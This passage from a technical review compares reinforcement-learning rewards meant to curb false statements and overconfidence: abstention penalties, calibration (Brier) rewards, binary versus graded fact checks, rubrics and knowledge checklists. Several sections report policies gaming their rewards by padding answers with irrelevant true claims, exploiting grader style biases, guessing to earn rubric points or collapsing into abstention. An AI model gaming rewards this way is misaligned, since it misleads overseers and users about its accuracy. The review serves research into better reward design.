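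Refusal can spread even when the checker is accurate. *KARL* (2026) reports that groups with only wrong answers and abstentions dominate what the policy learns about abstaining, so the policy abstains increasingly often early in training. Once every response in a group is "I don't know", the rewards are equal and learning stops, even on questions the policy could have learned to answer.

A KL penalty may not prevent this collapse into abstention, even though it pulls the policy back towards the original model, which answered nearly everything. *Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that this pull weakens along with the reward signal as the policy answers less often. In the paper's experiments, within ten training steps, a model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped answering questions it could still solve. The average reward rises towards 0 during such a collapse because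 the model stops losing reward for wrong answers, so the training curve looks like progress. The paper's proof covers simplified policies rather than ordinary language models, and in a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the policy eventually began answering again.

GRPO adds a further problem because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty, just as it cancels the size of gaps between rubric scores. If 15 of 16 responses abstain and one answers, that answer has an advantage of about 3.9 if it is right and −3.9 if it is wrong, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. Training therefore makes answering more likely whenever the answer is right more than half the time, even if the designers chose a penalty of 9 so that the model would answer only when it was more than 90% confident.

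*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) attributes an earlier failure to the same effect. Other researchers had stated the required confidence in the prompt and varied the penalty to match, but the model behaved the same at every confidence level. Most groups contained only one or two different reward values, so the size of the penalty cancelled out and training did little to teach the model to respond differently when the prompt required 90% confidence rather than 10%.

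Their method, RLEC, subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Large penalties can then dominate training, so the researchers multiply all the rewards for a target t by (1 − t)ᵇ and gradually raise b from 0 to 1. This shrinks the rewards most for high targets, but the threshold stays the same because the rewards for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions are all multiplied by the same factor.

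Raising the accuracy target in the prompt from 10% to 90% made a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model abstain on an average of 49% of questions across eight benchmarks, up from 19%. Its average accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%, which was still nine points below the target.

### Paying for honest confidence

Another approach has the model always answer and state how confident it is. A user or a program can then discard answers below any threshold, without retraining. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the model states a confidence of s, the reward is

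r = c − (s − c)²

The second term is the Brier score, a standard way to grade probability forecasts. With a stated confidence of 0.9, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong answer earns −0.81.

Honesty maximises this reward on average. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected squared error is (s − q)² + q(1 − q). Subtracting it from the expected value of c, which is q, gives an expected reward of

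q² − (s − q)²

The second part is zero only when s equals q. For the model with a 30% chance of being right, stating 0.3 earns 0.09 on average and stating 0.9 earns −0.27. A model that states its actual chance of being right earns q² on average, which grows with q, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Guessing still earns a small reward on average, but only if the model labels it as a guess.

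Both terms are necessary. If the reward contained only the squared error, a model could earn the maximum by giving a worthless answer with a confidence of 0. Damani and colleagues tried this reward, and accuracy fell to 0.

For their main experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose answers require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. Like the RLEC researchers, they left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. In the table, *calibration error* is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, after grouping answers with similar confidence. The last two columns show averages over six other sets of questions that the model didn't train on.

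| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Other sets: accuracy | Other sets: calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Binary reward, plus a second model that estimates confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR was about as accurate as the binary reward and far better calibrated. The model trained with the binary reward stated a confidence near 100% almost every time, although it was right only 63% of the time. This comparison slightly favors RLCR, because the other model was never asked for a confidence during training. The third row is a fairer test, and RLCR's advantage there is small. Its practical benefit over that setup is that it needs only one model.

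Low calibration error doesn't guarantee that the confidences are useful. A model that gave 62% confidence to every HotpotQA answer would have a calibration error close to 0, but its confidences wouldn't show which answers to trust. A better test is how often a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one, counting ties as half. The figure was 69% for RLCR and 50% for the binary reward, which is no better than chance. RLCR's confidences separate right answers from wrong ones only moderately well. On questions unlike those in training, the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted each other.

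### Does the result hold for other models?

Damani and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other models. For OLMo-2-7B, RLCR's calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.09, compared with 0.38 for the binary reward. For Qwen3-8B the improvement was smaller, from 0.36 to 0.23. RLCR's accuracy was within a point of the binary reward's for both models.

Researchers who tried the method in 2026 had less success. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes several training runs with Qwen3-14B and a similar reward. In the longest run, which lasted 437 steps, average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The researchers had tuned these runs only lightly, so they conclude only that calibration didn't emerge easily. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested an RLCR model on maths problems and found that it stated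 high confidence for most answers, almost never stated very low confidence, and remained overconfident overall.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) offers a plausible reason. Reinforcement learning can only favour one stated confidence over another if the policy generates both, and the models in that study rarely varied their stated confidence on a given question. If every response to a hard question gives a confidence of 0.9, training provides no signal that 0.4 would have earned more reward. Training with RLCR and two similar methods improved calibration error, but the stated confidences became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning doubled the number of different confidences the policy generated, and both measures improved.

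Che and colleagues nevertheless recommend training the model to state its confidence and applying the abstention threshold only when people use it. A model that always reports a confidence can't abstain during training, so it keeps receiving a training signal. In their language-model experiments, this improved accuracy and calibration while also raising the share of questions answered.

### The same incentive in a rubric

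None of these studies trained a model on rubric scores, but the same arithmetic about guessing applies to rubrics. Suppose a criterion asks for a specific fact and nothing in the rubric penalises errors. A policy that leaves the fact out gets no points for that criterion, while one that guesses sometimes gets the criterion's weight. Partial credit doesn't change this. Kalai and colleagues make a similar point about WildBench, the only one of the ten benchmarks they examined that doesn't use binary grading. In WildBench, a language model uses a rubric to rate responses from 1 to 10, and "I don't know" may get a lower rating than a fair response that contains a hallucination.

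A criterion against false statements discourages guessing, but how much depends on its weight. Gunjal and colleagues gave an essential point a weight of 1.0 and avoiding falsehoods a weight of 0.9. With these weights, if a response is otherwise accurate, guessing at the essential point raises the expected reward when the chance of being right is above 0.9 / 1.9, or 47%. If the grader is as poor at spotting falsehoods as in the earlier example of reward gain, where the effective weight of this criterion was only about 0.3, the threshold falls to about 24%.

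## Do graded rewards reduce false statements in long answers?

The most direct way to train a model to make fewer false claims is to reward factual precision, the share of its claims that search results support. But precision doesn't measure completeness or relevance, and Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta warn that a model can raise it by saying little or by straying from the question.

Their reward therefore has three parts. If an answer makes T claims and the evidence supports F of them, the reward is

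r = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

The first part is precision, the second rewards detail, and the third helps maintain relevance and general quality. An answer in the wrong format gets −1. The 1 added to the denominator of the first part prevents division by zero, but it also penalises very short answers. On that part, an answer with a single claim, which is correct, scores 0.5, while one with 40 correct claims out of 50 scores 0.78.

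Chen, Kulikov and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on its own most accurate answers to about 3,000 questions, then trained it with GRPO on 4,000 more. The table shows averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Parts of the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
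| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

In the paper's headline result, shown in the fourth row, the share of unsupported claims fell by 23.1 points, from 55.0% to 31.9%, and answers contained 23% more supported facts. That run set λ to 0, which removed one of the reward's three parts.

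Rewarding precision alone didn't produce the short answers the researchers had warned about. Supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0, perhaps because of the extra 1 in the denominator. Instead, the policy exploited the reward by giving less relevant answers, and rewarding detail made this worse. When the reward included precision and detail but not relevance, the policy had the best precision in the table and the lowest win rate, because it added general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. Adding a judge that compares whole answers corrected most of this but lowered precision by one or two points.

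The number of unsupported claims per answer also halved, from 22.1 to 10.8. The count matters because a longer answer can contain more errors even if its error rate falls.

The tests make the gain look somewhat stronger or weaker than it is, for two reasons. An unsupported claim may still be true, since the search may have missed the evidence. The tests also measured precision with VeriScore, the same procedure that supplied the reward. They used different models to extract and check the claims, but no person checked the answers.

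### One bit for the whole answer

Chen, Asai and colleagues used the binary reward described earlier, which is 1 if a grader finds no contradiction between the answer and a set of retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. They compared it with two graded rewards: a score from 0 to 10 for overall quality, and the share of the answer's claims that the retrieved pages support.

The first two columns below show the share of incorrect claims in long answers, averaged over biographies and questions about people, places and things, many of them obscure. GPT-4.1 models checked the claims, and Qwen3-32B supplied the reward. The third column shows wrong short answers, and the last shows the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval.

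| Reward | Long answers, Qwen3-4B | Long answers, Qwen3-8B | Short answers, Qwen3-8B | AlpacaEval, Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 66.2% | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7% |
| Holistic score | 68.1% | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0% |
| Share of claims supported | 46.9% | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2% |
| One bit | 37.7% | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9% |

The one-bit reward reduced false claims the most and left the AlpacaEval score almost unchanged. In Qwen3-8B's biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. False claims therefore fell from about 21 per biography to 5. This is the clearest evidence in this section that training can reduce false claims with little loss in the number of correct ones, though it comes from a single set of prompts.

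Training on the holistic score slightly increased the share of false claims. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the holistic score by only 0.1, because the judge gave more weight to how thoroughly the answer covered the subject. This baseline had no list of criteria, so its failure doesn't show what training on a rubric would have done.

On the 8-billion-parameter model, the claim-share baseline came within about three points of the one-bit reward in long answers, but its AlpacaEval score fell by 12.5 points. Chen, Asai and colleagues take this drop as a sign that graded rewards encourage hacking. However, they describe the baseline only as the percentage of correct claims, with no terms for detail or relevance. Meta's ablation had already shown that rewarding precision alone lowers the win rate and that adding a relevance term restores it. The AlpacaEval drop is therefore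 expected for an incomplete version of Meta's reward and provides little evidence about the complete one. The claim-share run also ended after 1,000 steps instead of the usual 2,000, because longer training damaged the model's other abilities.

On short questions, the one-bit reward gives "I don't know" the same credit as a right answer, while Meta's formula gives an answer without claims no credit for precision or detail. After training with the one-bit reward, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of questions from PopQA, which asks about people and things of varying fame, and on 27.5% of the science questions in GPQA. When it did answer, it was right 40.2% of the time on PopQA, up from 22.3%, and 60.9% on GPQA, up from 49.4%. Most of the abstentions replaced wrong answers. The overall share of right answers on PopQA fell only from about 20% to 18%, and when the researchers told the model to guess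 anyway, it was as accurate as before training.

### Was it the single bit that helped?

Three further runs are relevant here. In the first, the same grader read the same retrieved pages but gave a rating from 0 to 10 instead of a binary verdict, and the policy learned to exploit the grader's bias toward certain styles. This is close to a controlled comparison of graded and binary rewards, and the binary reward worked better.

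The rating scale may be part of the problem. The instructions reserved 8 to 10 for answers that the grader was very confident contained no error, 3 to 4 for one clear contradiction, and 0 to 2 for several. The rating therefore measured the grader's confidence more than the amount of error, so three error-free answers could get an 8, a 9 and a 10. GRPO turns such differences into advantages, as in the earlier example where a single missed detail had the same effect as a falsehood. A scale based on the number of errors might have worked better.

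In the second run, however, the researchers converted the share of supported claims into a binary reward of 1 if at least half of the claims had support and 0 otherwise. The quality of the answers still suffered, so making the reward binary isn't enough on its own. The threshold was also very lax, since an answer could earn full marks with half of its claims unsupported.

In the third, the reward was the share of claims that the pages did not contradict. The policy produced true statements of little relevance, much as Meta's did without its relevance term. Chen, Asai and colleagues conclude that their reward works because it both checks the answer as a whole and gives a binary result.

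Even with that combination, the easiest way to earn the reward is to say less. If each claim has a 95% chance of passing, an answer with 10 claims passes 60% of the time and one with 30 claims only 21%. In one set of runs with a KL penalty of 0.001, the policy wrote brief, uninformative answers. Raising the penalty to 0.003 kept the policy close enough to the original model to prevent this. The main Qwen3-8B run used 0.001 without this problem, so the penalty needed probably differs between models.

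### The two rewards in other hands

In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared the one-bit reward with a graded reward that included Meta's detail and relevance terms, training five models with each. Chen, Asai and colleagues had not made this comparison. The table shows precision averaged over five benchmarks. The last column shows Luo, Peng and colleagues' own method, which uses no reward.

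| Model | Original | Graded reward | One-bit reward | Calibration-aware generation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.1% | 55.5% | 54.9% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2% | 60.3% | 62.7% | 70.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7% | 64.9% | 63.8% | 72.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.4% | 54.4% | 54.6% | 65.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.9% | 63.0% | 62.6% | 70.4% |

Both rewards had similarly little effect on precision, changing it by at most 2.5 points in any model. The original papers reported gains of more than 20 points, and Meta's also used Llama-3.1-8B. On the two Llama models, both rewards raised the number of supported facts relative to a target by 10 to 13 points. Precision stayed about the same, which implies that those models also made more unsupported claims.

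These figures may understate what both rewards can do, because researchers who rerun a rival method as a baseline have little reason to tune it carefully. But a team with no competing method also had trouble. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five ways of training models to be factual, including Meta's. Their version of Meta's training raised precision only from 35.8% to 36.9% on biographies and from 61.9% to 64.7% on general factual requests, and the number of supported claims fell slightly on both. They ran only about a tenth of the original amount of training and trained only a small set of added weights, and the reward hardly rose. They acknowledge that their results reflect the limited training more than the method itself.

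Their findings about measurement are harder to dismiss. VeriScore and similar tools give credit for any supported claim, even an irrelevant one. Of the biographies from the model trained with Meta's reward, 36% contained irrelevant claims. Removing such claims lowered measured precision by 4 to 15 points for every method that gave long answers. Changing the source of evidence or the judge changed the scores more than any of the five training methods did. By that standard, the three-point gap between the claim-share and one-bit rewards on Qwen3-8B is too small to mean much, but the gaps between the original and trained models in the first two papers are too large to attribute to noise.

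### Leaving out what the model doubts

The method in the last column of the table above, which Luo and colleagues call calibration-aware generation, improved precision by 8 to 11 points where both rewards failed. It applies the idea behind the confidence rewards in the previous section to each step of a long answer.

The model first reasons about the question as usual. VeriScore then checks each step of the reasoning, and the researchers label the step reliable if the share of supported claims is above a threshold. GPT-5 edits the model's final answer to keep what the reliable steps support, drop or soften the rest, and add nothing new. The model then learns by imitation to produce the reasoning, the labels and the edited answer in one pass. When people later use the model, it has to label the reliability of its own steps without search.

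In a sample of 1,000 answers, the editing alone raised precision from 67.8% to 79.8%, and a check by GPT-5 found that 96% of the edited answers contained only information from the original reasoning and answer. The model could therefore become more accurate without new information, by leaving out uncertain claims.

Refusing whole questions is too blunt a way to reduce false statements in long answers. When Luo and colleagues trained models to refuse questions they were likely to get wrong, Qwen3-8B's combined score for precision and detail fell from 65.6 to 30.2, because a refusal also leaves out the facts the model knew. Calibration-aware generation raised the same score to 69.1, but it made the answers less detailed. Qwen3-8B's recall, which here means its number of supported facts relative to a typical number for the benchmark, fell from 79.4% to 73.1%. After further training in which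 the smaller models learned from a larger one, the final answers were still 56% to 63% shorter than the original models'.

### Adding a rubric for content

Unlike the rewards discussed so far, a rubric specifies what an answer should contain. An earlier section described how training on ordinary rubrics lowered ratings for factual correctness. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical model from the Chinese company Baichuan, describes the same problem. Once the company's earlier model met most of the common criteria, it began adding rarer clinical details to earn the remaining points, which raised the risk of false claims. For the new model, Baichuan kept the rubric and added a second grader that splits each answer into claims and searches medical sources for each one.

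When a new claim has the same meaning as one already checked, the system reuses the earlier verdict, which cuts the number of searches by about 85%. This can go wrong when two claims differ only in a dose. For example, a statement recommending 180 milliequivalents of bicarbonate might be given the verdict on one recommending 150.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, tested how such parts work together. They wrote a rubric of required and optional points for each of 4,000 prompts, half of which came with a document to answer from. They then trained two small models with rewards built from three parts:

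- G is 1 if every factual sentence in the answer has support, and 0 otherwise
- C is the coverage of the rubric, in which optional points count only once the answer includes every required one
- R is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, and 0 otherwise

The soft mix is 0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1R. The third row below adapts Meta's reward, with G in place of precision. "DeepSeek" is a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that was trained to reason using DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The figures are averages over four benchmarks.

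| Reward | Qwen3-4B: fully grounded | Coverage | Claims | DeepSeek: fully grounded | Coverage | Claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 | 20.6% | 36.4% | 19.4 |
| Grounding (G) | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 | 51.2% | 16.3% | 8.6 |
| G, detail and R | 30.8% | 41.8% | 19.9 | 49.6% | 22.3% | 8.9 |
| Half G, half C | 25.8% | 48.0% | 23.0 | 49.9% | 45.7% | 17.3 |
| Soft mix | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 | 38.2% | 46.1% | 17.8 |
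| Rubric (C) | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 | 14.9% | 52.8% | 34.5 |

Training on the rubric alone reduced Qwen3-4B's share of fully grounded answers from 21.4% to 9.7%, but the answers also grew from 16 claims to 36, and a single unsupported claim keeps an answer from counting as fully grounded. If every claim has the same chance of being supported, independently of the others, these shares correspond to 91% support per claim before training and about 94% after. At the original 91%, only 3% of answers with 36 claims would be fully grounded. On FACTS Grounding alone, the benchmark with documents supplied, the added length would have reduced fully grounded answers from 44% to about 8% under the same assumption, but they fell only to 25%.

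Claims in one answer aren't independent, so these rates are rough. But they fit the paper's remark that support per claim changed much less during training than the other two measures, and the earlier finding by Mahmoud and colleagues that answers with more rubric content contained more false claims but not a higher share of them. The rubric mainly made the model produce far more statements, rather than making each one less reliable. By the same rough arithmetic, the average answer went from about 1.5 unsupported claims to 2.3. A reader who wants the facts may accept that increase, but a patient could be harmed by acting on one wrong statement out of 36.

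"Unsupported" is also a stricter standard than "false" here. When a prompt came with a document, a true statement counted against the answer if the document didn't contain it.

Training on grounding alone roughly doubled the share of answers rated fully grounded or better, but it reduced coverage, by more than half on DeepSeek. In early runs, DeepSeek's answers shrank within a few steps, and the researchers had to add a penalty for very short ones. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, also found that models avoided false statements by including less information in their answers.

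One entry in the detailed results looks wrong, and it affects the averages for Qwen3-4B. On biographies written from memory, the original model covers 39% of the rubric, while every trained version covers only 4% or 5%. Such different rewards are unlikely to have caused the same drop, so the original model was probably tested under other conditions. Averaged over the other three benchmarks, the original model covers 48% of the rubric, and 25% of its answers are fully grounded. The corresponding figures are 43% and 55% for grounding alone, 65% and 36% for the soft mix, and 71% and 13% for the rubric alone. Without the biographies, then, the soft mix does much better than the original model on both measures, and grounding alone reduces coverage much less than it does in the published average.

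### Gates and sums

If the parts are multiplied, an answer earns credit for coverage only if every sentence has support. Chai and colleagues used this kind of hard gate for forecasting. But most answers from a small model contain at least one unsupported sentence, so they all get 0 and the policy can't learn which of them covered the question best. Wang, Yang and colleagues report that multiplied rewards shared the main weakness of grounding alone, which is poor performance on tasks unlike those in training, but they give figures only for rewards that add the parts.

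Training on grounding alone roughly halved Qwen3-4B's win rate against a fixed opponent in creative writing, from 20.8% to 10.8%. Training with the soft mix instead raised it to 29.2%, and training on the rubric alone raised it to 37.6%. On CL-bench, which scores tasks against checklists, DeepSeek's score fell from 6.4% to 1.7% with grounding alone and rose to 9.5% with the soft mix. The rubric's gain in writing is consistent with *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, which found that writing was the only field to improve under an ordinary weighted sum.

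Adding the grounding and coverage rewards together also has a defect. In the soft mix, an answer loses its 0.5 for grounding as soon as it contains one unsupported sentence, and further unsupported sentences don't lower the reward. A policy that is likely to write at least one unsupported sentence therefore does best by covering as much of the rubric as it can. This may be why the soft mix increased Qwen3-4B's claims from 16 to 25 and improved its grounding only modestly. The DeepSeek model did better. With half the reward for grounding and half for coverage, it was almost as fully grounded as when it was rewarded for grounding alone, and it covered nearly three times as much of the rubric.

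Replacing the all-or-nothing G with the share of sentences that are correct would make every additional error lower the reward. FORK, a reward from Ryu and colleagues that combines precision with coverage, works roughly this way.

### A checklist of what the model already knows

An ordinary rubric asks for facts whether or not the policy knows them, and so it rewards guessing. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by building each checklist from the model's own answers. Working at the Chinese company Baidu, they

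1. have the original model answer each question eight times;
2. split the answers into claims and check each one against Wikipedia;
3. put the most important supported claims, about 11 per question, on the checklist;
4. use the supported and refuted claims to train a second model that estimates whether a claim is true.

Every item on the checklist is therefore a fact that the model has stated correctly at least once. During training, the policy earns credit for including these facts and for not contradicting them, and the second model scores the truth of everything in the answer. This stage requires no lookups, so calculating the reward takes about a fifth as long as with FActScore. The second model is 83% accurate on a balanced test of true and false claims.

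The table shows what each part contributed for Qwen2.5-14B. Recall is the number of supported facts relative to a target of 32, and the win rate is against the original model on a different benchmark, LongFact.

| Reward | FActScore precision on biographies | LongWiki precision | LongWiki recall | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 46.8% | 43.5% | 66.1% | – |
| Checklist only | 48.8% | 42.4% | 67.8% | 95.0% |
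| Half checklist, half truth | 61.2% | 55.2% | 68.1% | 94.6% |
| Truth only | 69.6% | 72.4% | 36.9% | 36.8% |

The checklist reward alone barely changed precision, even though two thirds of it depended on not contradicting the checklist. An answer makes many more claims than a checklist has items, and the checklist can't catch mistakes in claims it doesn't cover. Rewarding truth alone gave the highest precision but cut recall almost in half. Combining the two rewards improved precision by 12 to 14 points on these benchmarks without lowering recall, so the loss of detail under other rewards is avoidable.

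The policy's 95% win rate is also a reason for caution about judges, because its precision had hardly changed. The judge, GPT-4.1, had instructions to consider factuality as well as thoroughness, but it still preferred the longer answers.

The gain in precision depends on the starting model. The 14-billion-parameter model in the table had been trained only to predict text. When Li, Wang and colleagues applied the method to a version that already followed instructions, precision on LongFact rose only from 78.8% to 80.8%, while recall, measured against a target of 64 facts, rose from 41.2% to 68.6%. Those figures imply that the average answer went from roughly 7 unsupported claims to 10, even though a smaller share of its claims were unsupported. The method also can't correct a misconception that appears in Wikipedia, or teach a fact that never appears in the model's answers.

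### Binary or graded?

The strongest argument for a binary reward is that it gives a model fewer ways to earn credit without being accurate. Adding true but irrelevant sentences raises the share of claims that are correct, but it doesn't change a binary reward. Small differences in style can raise a rating from 8 to 9, but they seldom make a grader pass an answer that contradicts the evidence. A binary reward also gives a model credit for admitting that it doesn't know. It did better than a 0-to-10 rating in a comparison that used the same grader and evidence for both.

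The argument for graded rewards is that they can distinguish between answers that a binary reward scores the same. With a binary reward, an answer with one wrong date and an answer with twenty made-up claims both get 0. If a model almost always makes some mistake in a long answer, most groups of responses have identical rewards and the model learns nothing from them. A binary accuracy reward also doesn't reward the model for including information, so training relies on the KL penalty to preserve the content that the original model would have written. That may be enough when the original answers were already thorough, but it can't help with content that the original model tended to leave out. The rubric and checklist helped the model include such content, which no accuracy check could do.

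Direct comparisons of binary and graded rewards don't settle which works better. Chen, Asai and colleagues found a clear advantage for the binary reward, but the graded reward they tested had no relevance term. Luo and colleagues included that term and found no consistent difference, but neither reward worked well in their experiments. Amatya and colleagues also found differences between judges and between sources of evidence that would hide a small advantage for either reward.

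The effect of a reward on false statements has depended more on what it checks than on how many values it can take. The holistic score and the two rubric-style rewards without a separate check for truth (Wang, Yang and colleagues; Li, Wang and colleagues) were all graded, and none clearly lowered the rate of false statements. Rewards that checked answers against evidence lowered it substantially in the original experiments, whether they were pass-or-fail or measured the share of claims that passed. For short factual answers, where abstaining is acceptable and there is little content to lose, the pass-or-fail reward looks like the better choice. For a medical or research answer that must include certain points, a sum of coverage and claim-by-claim accuracy fits better, provided that each additional false claim still lowers the score.
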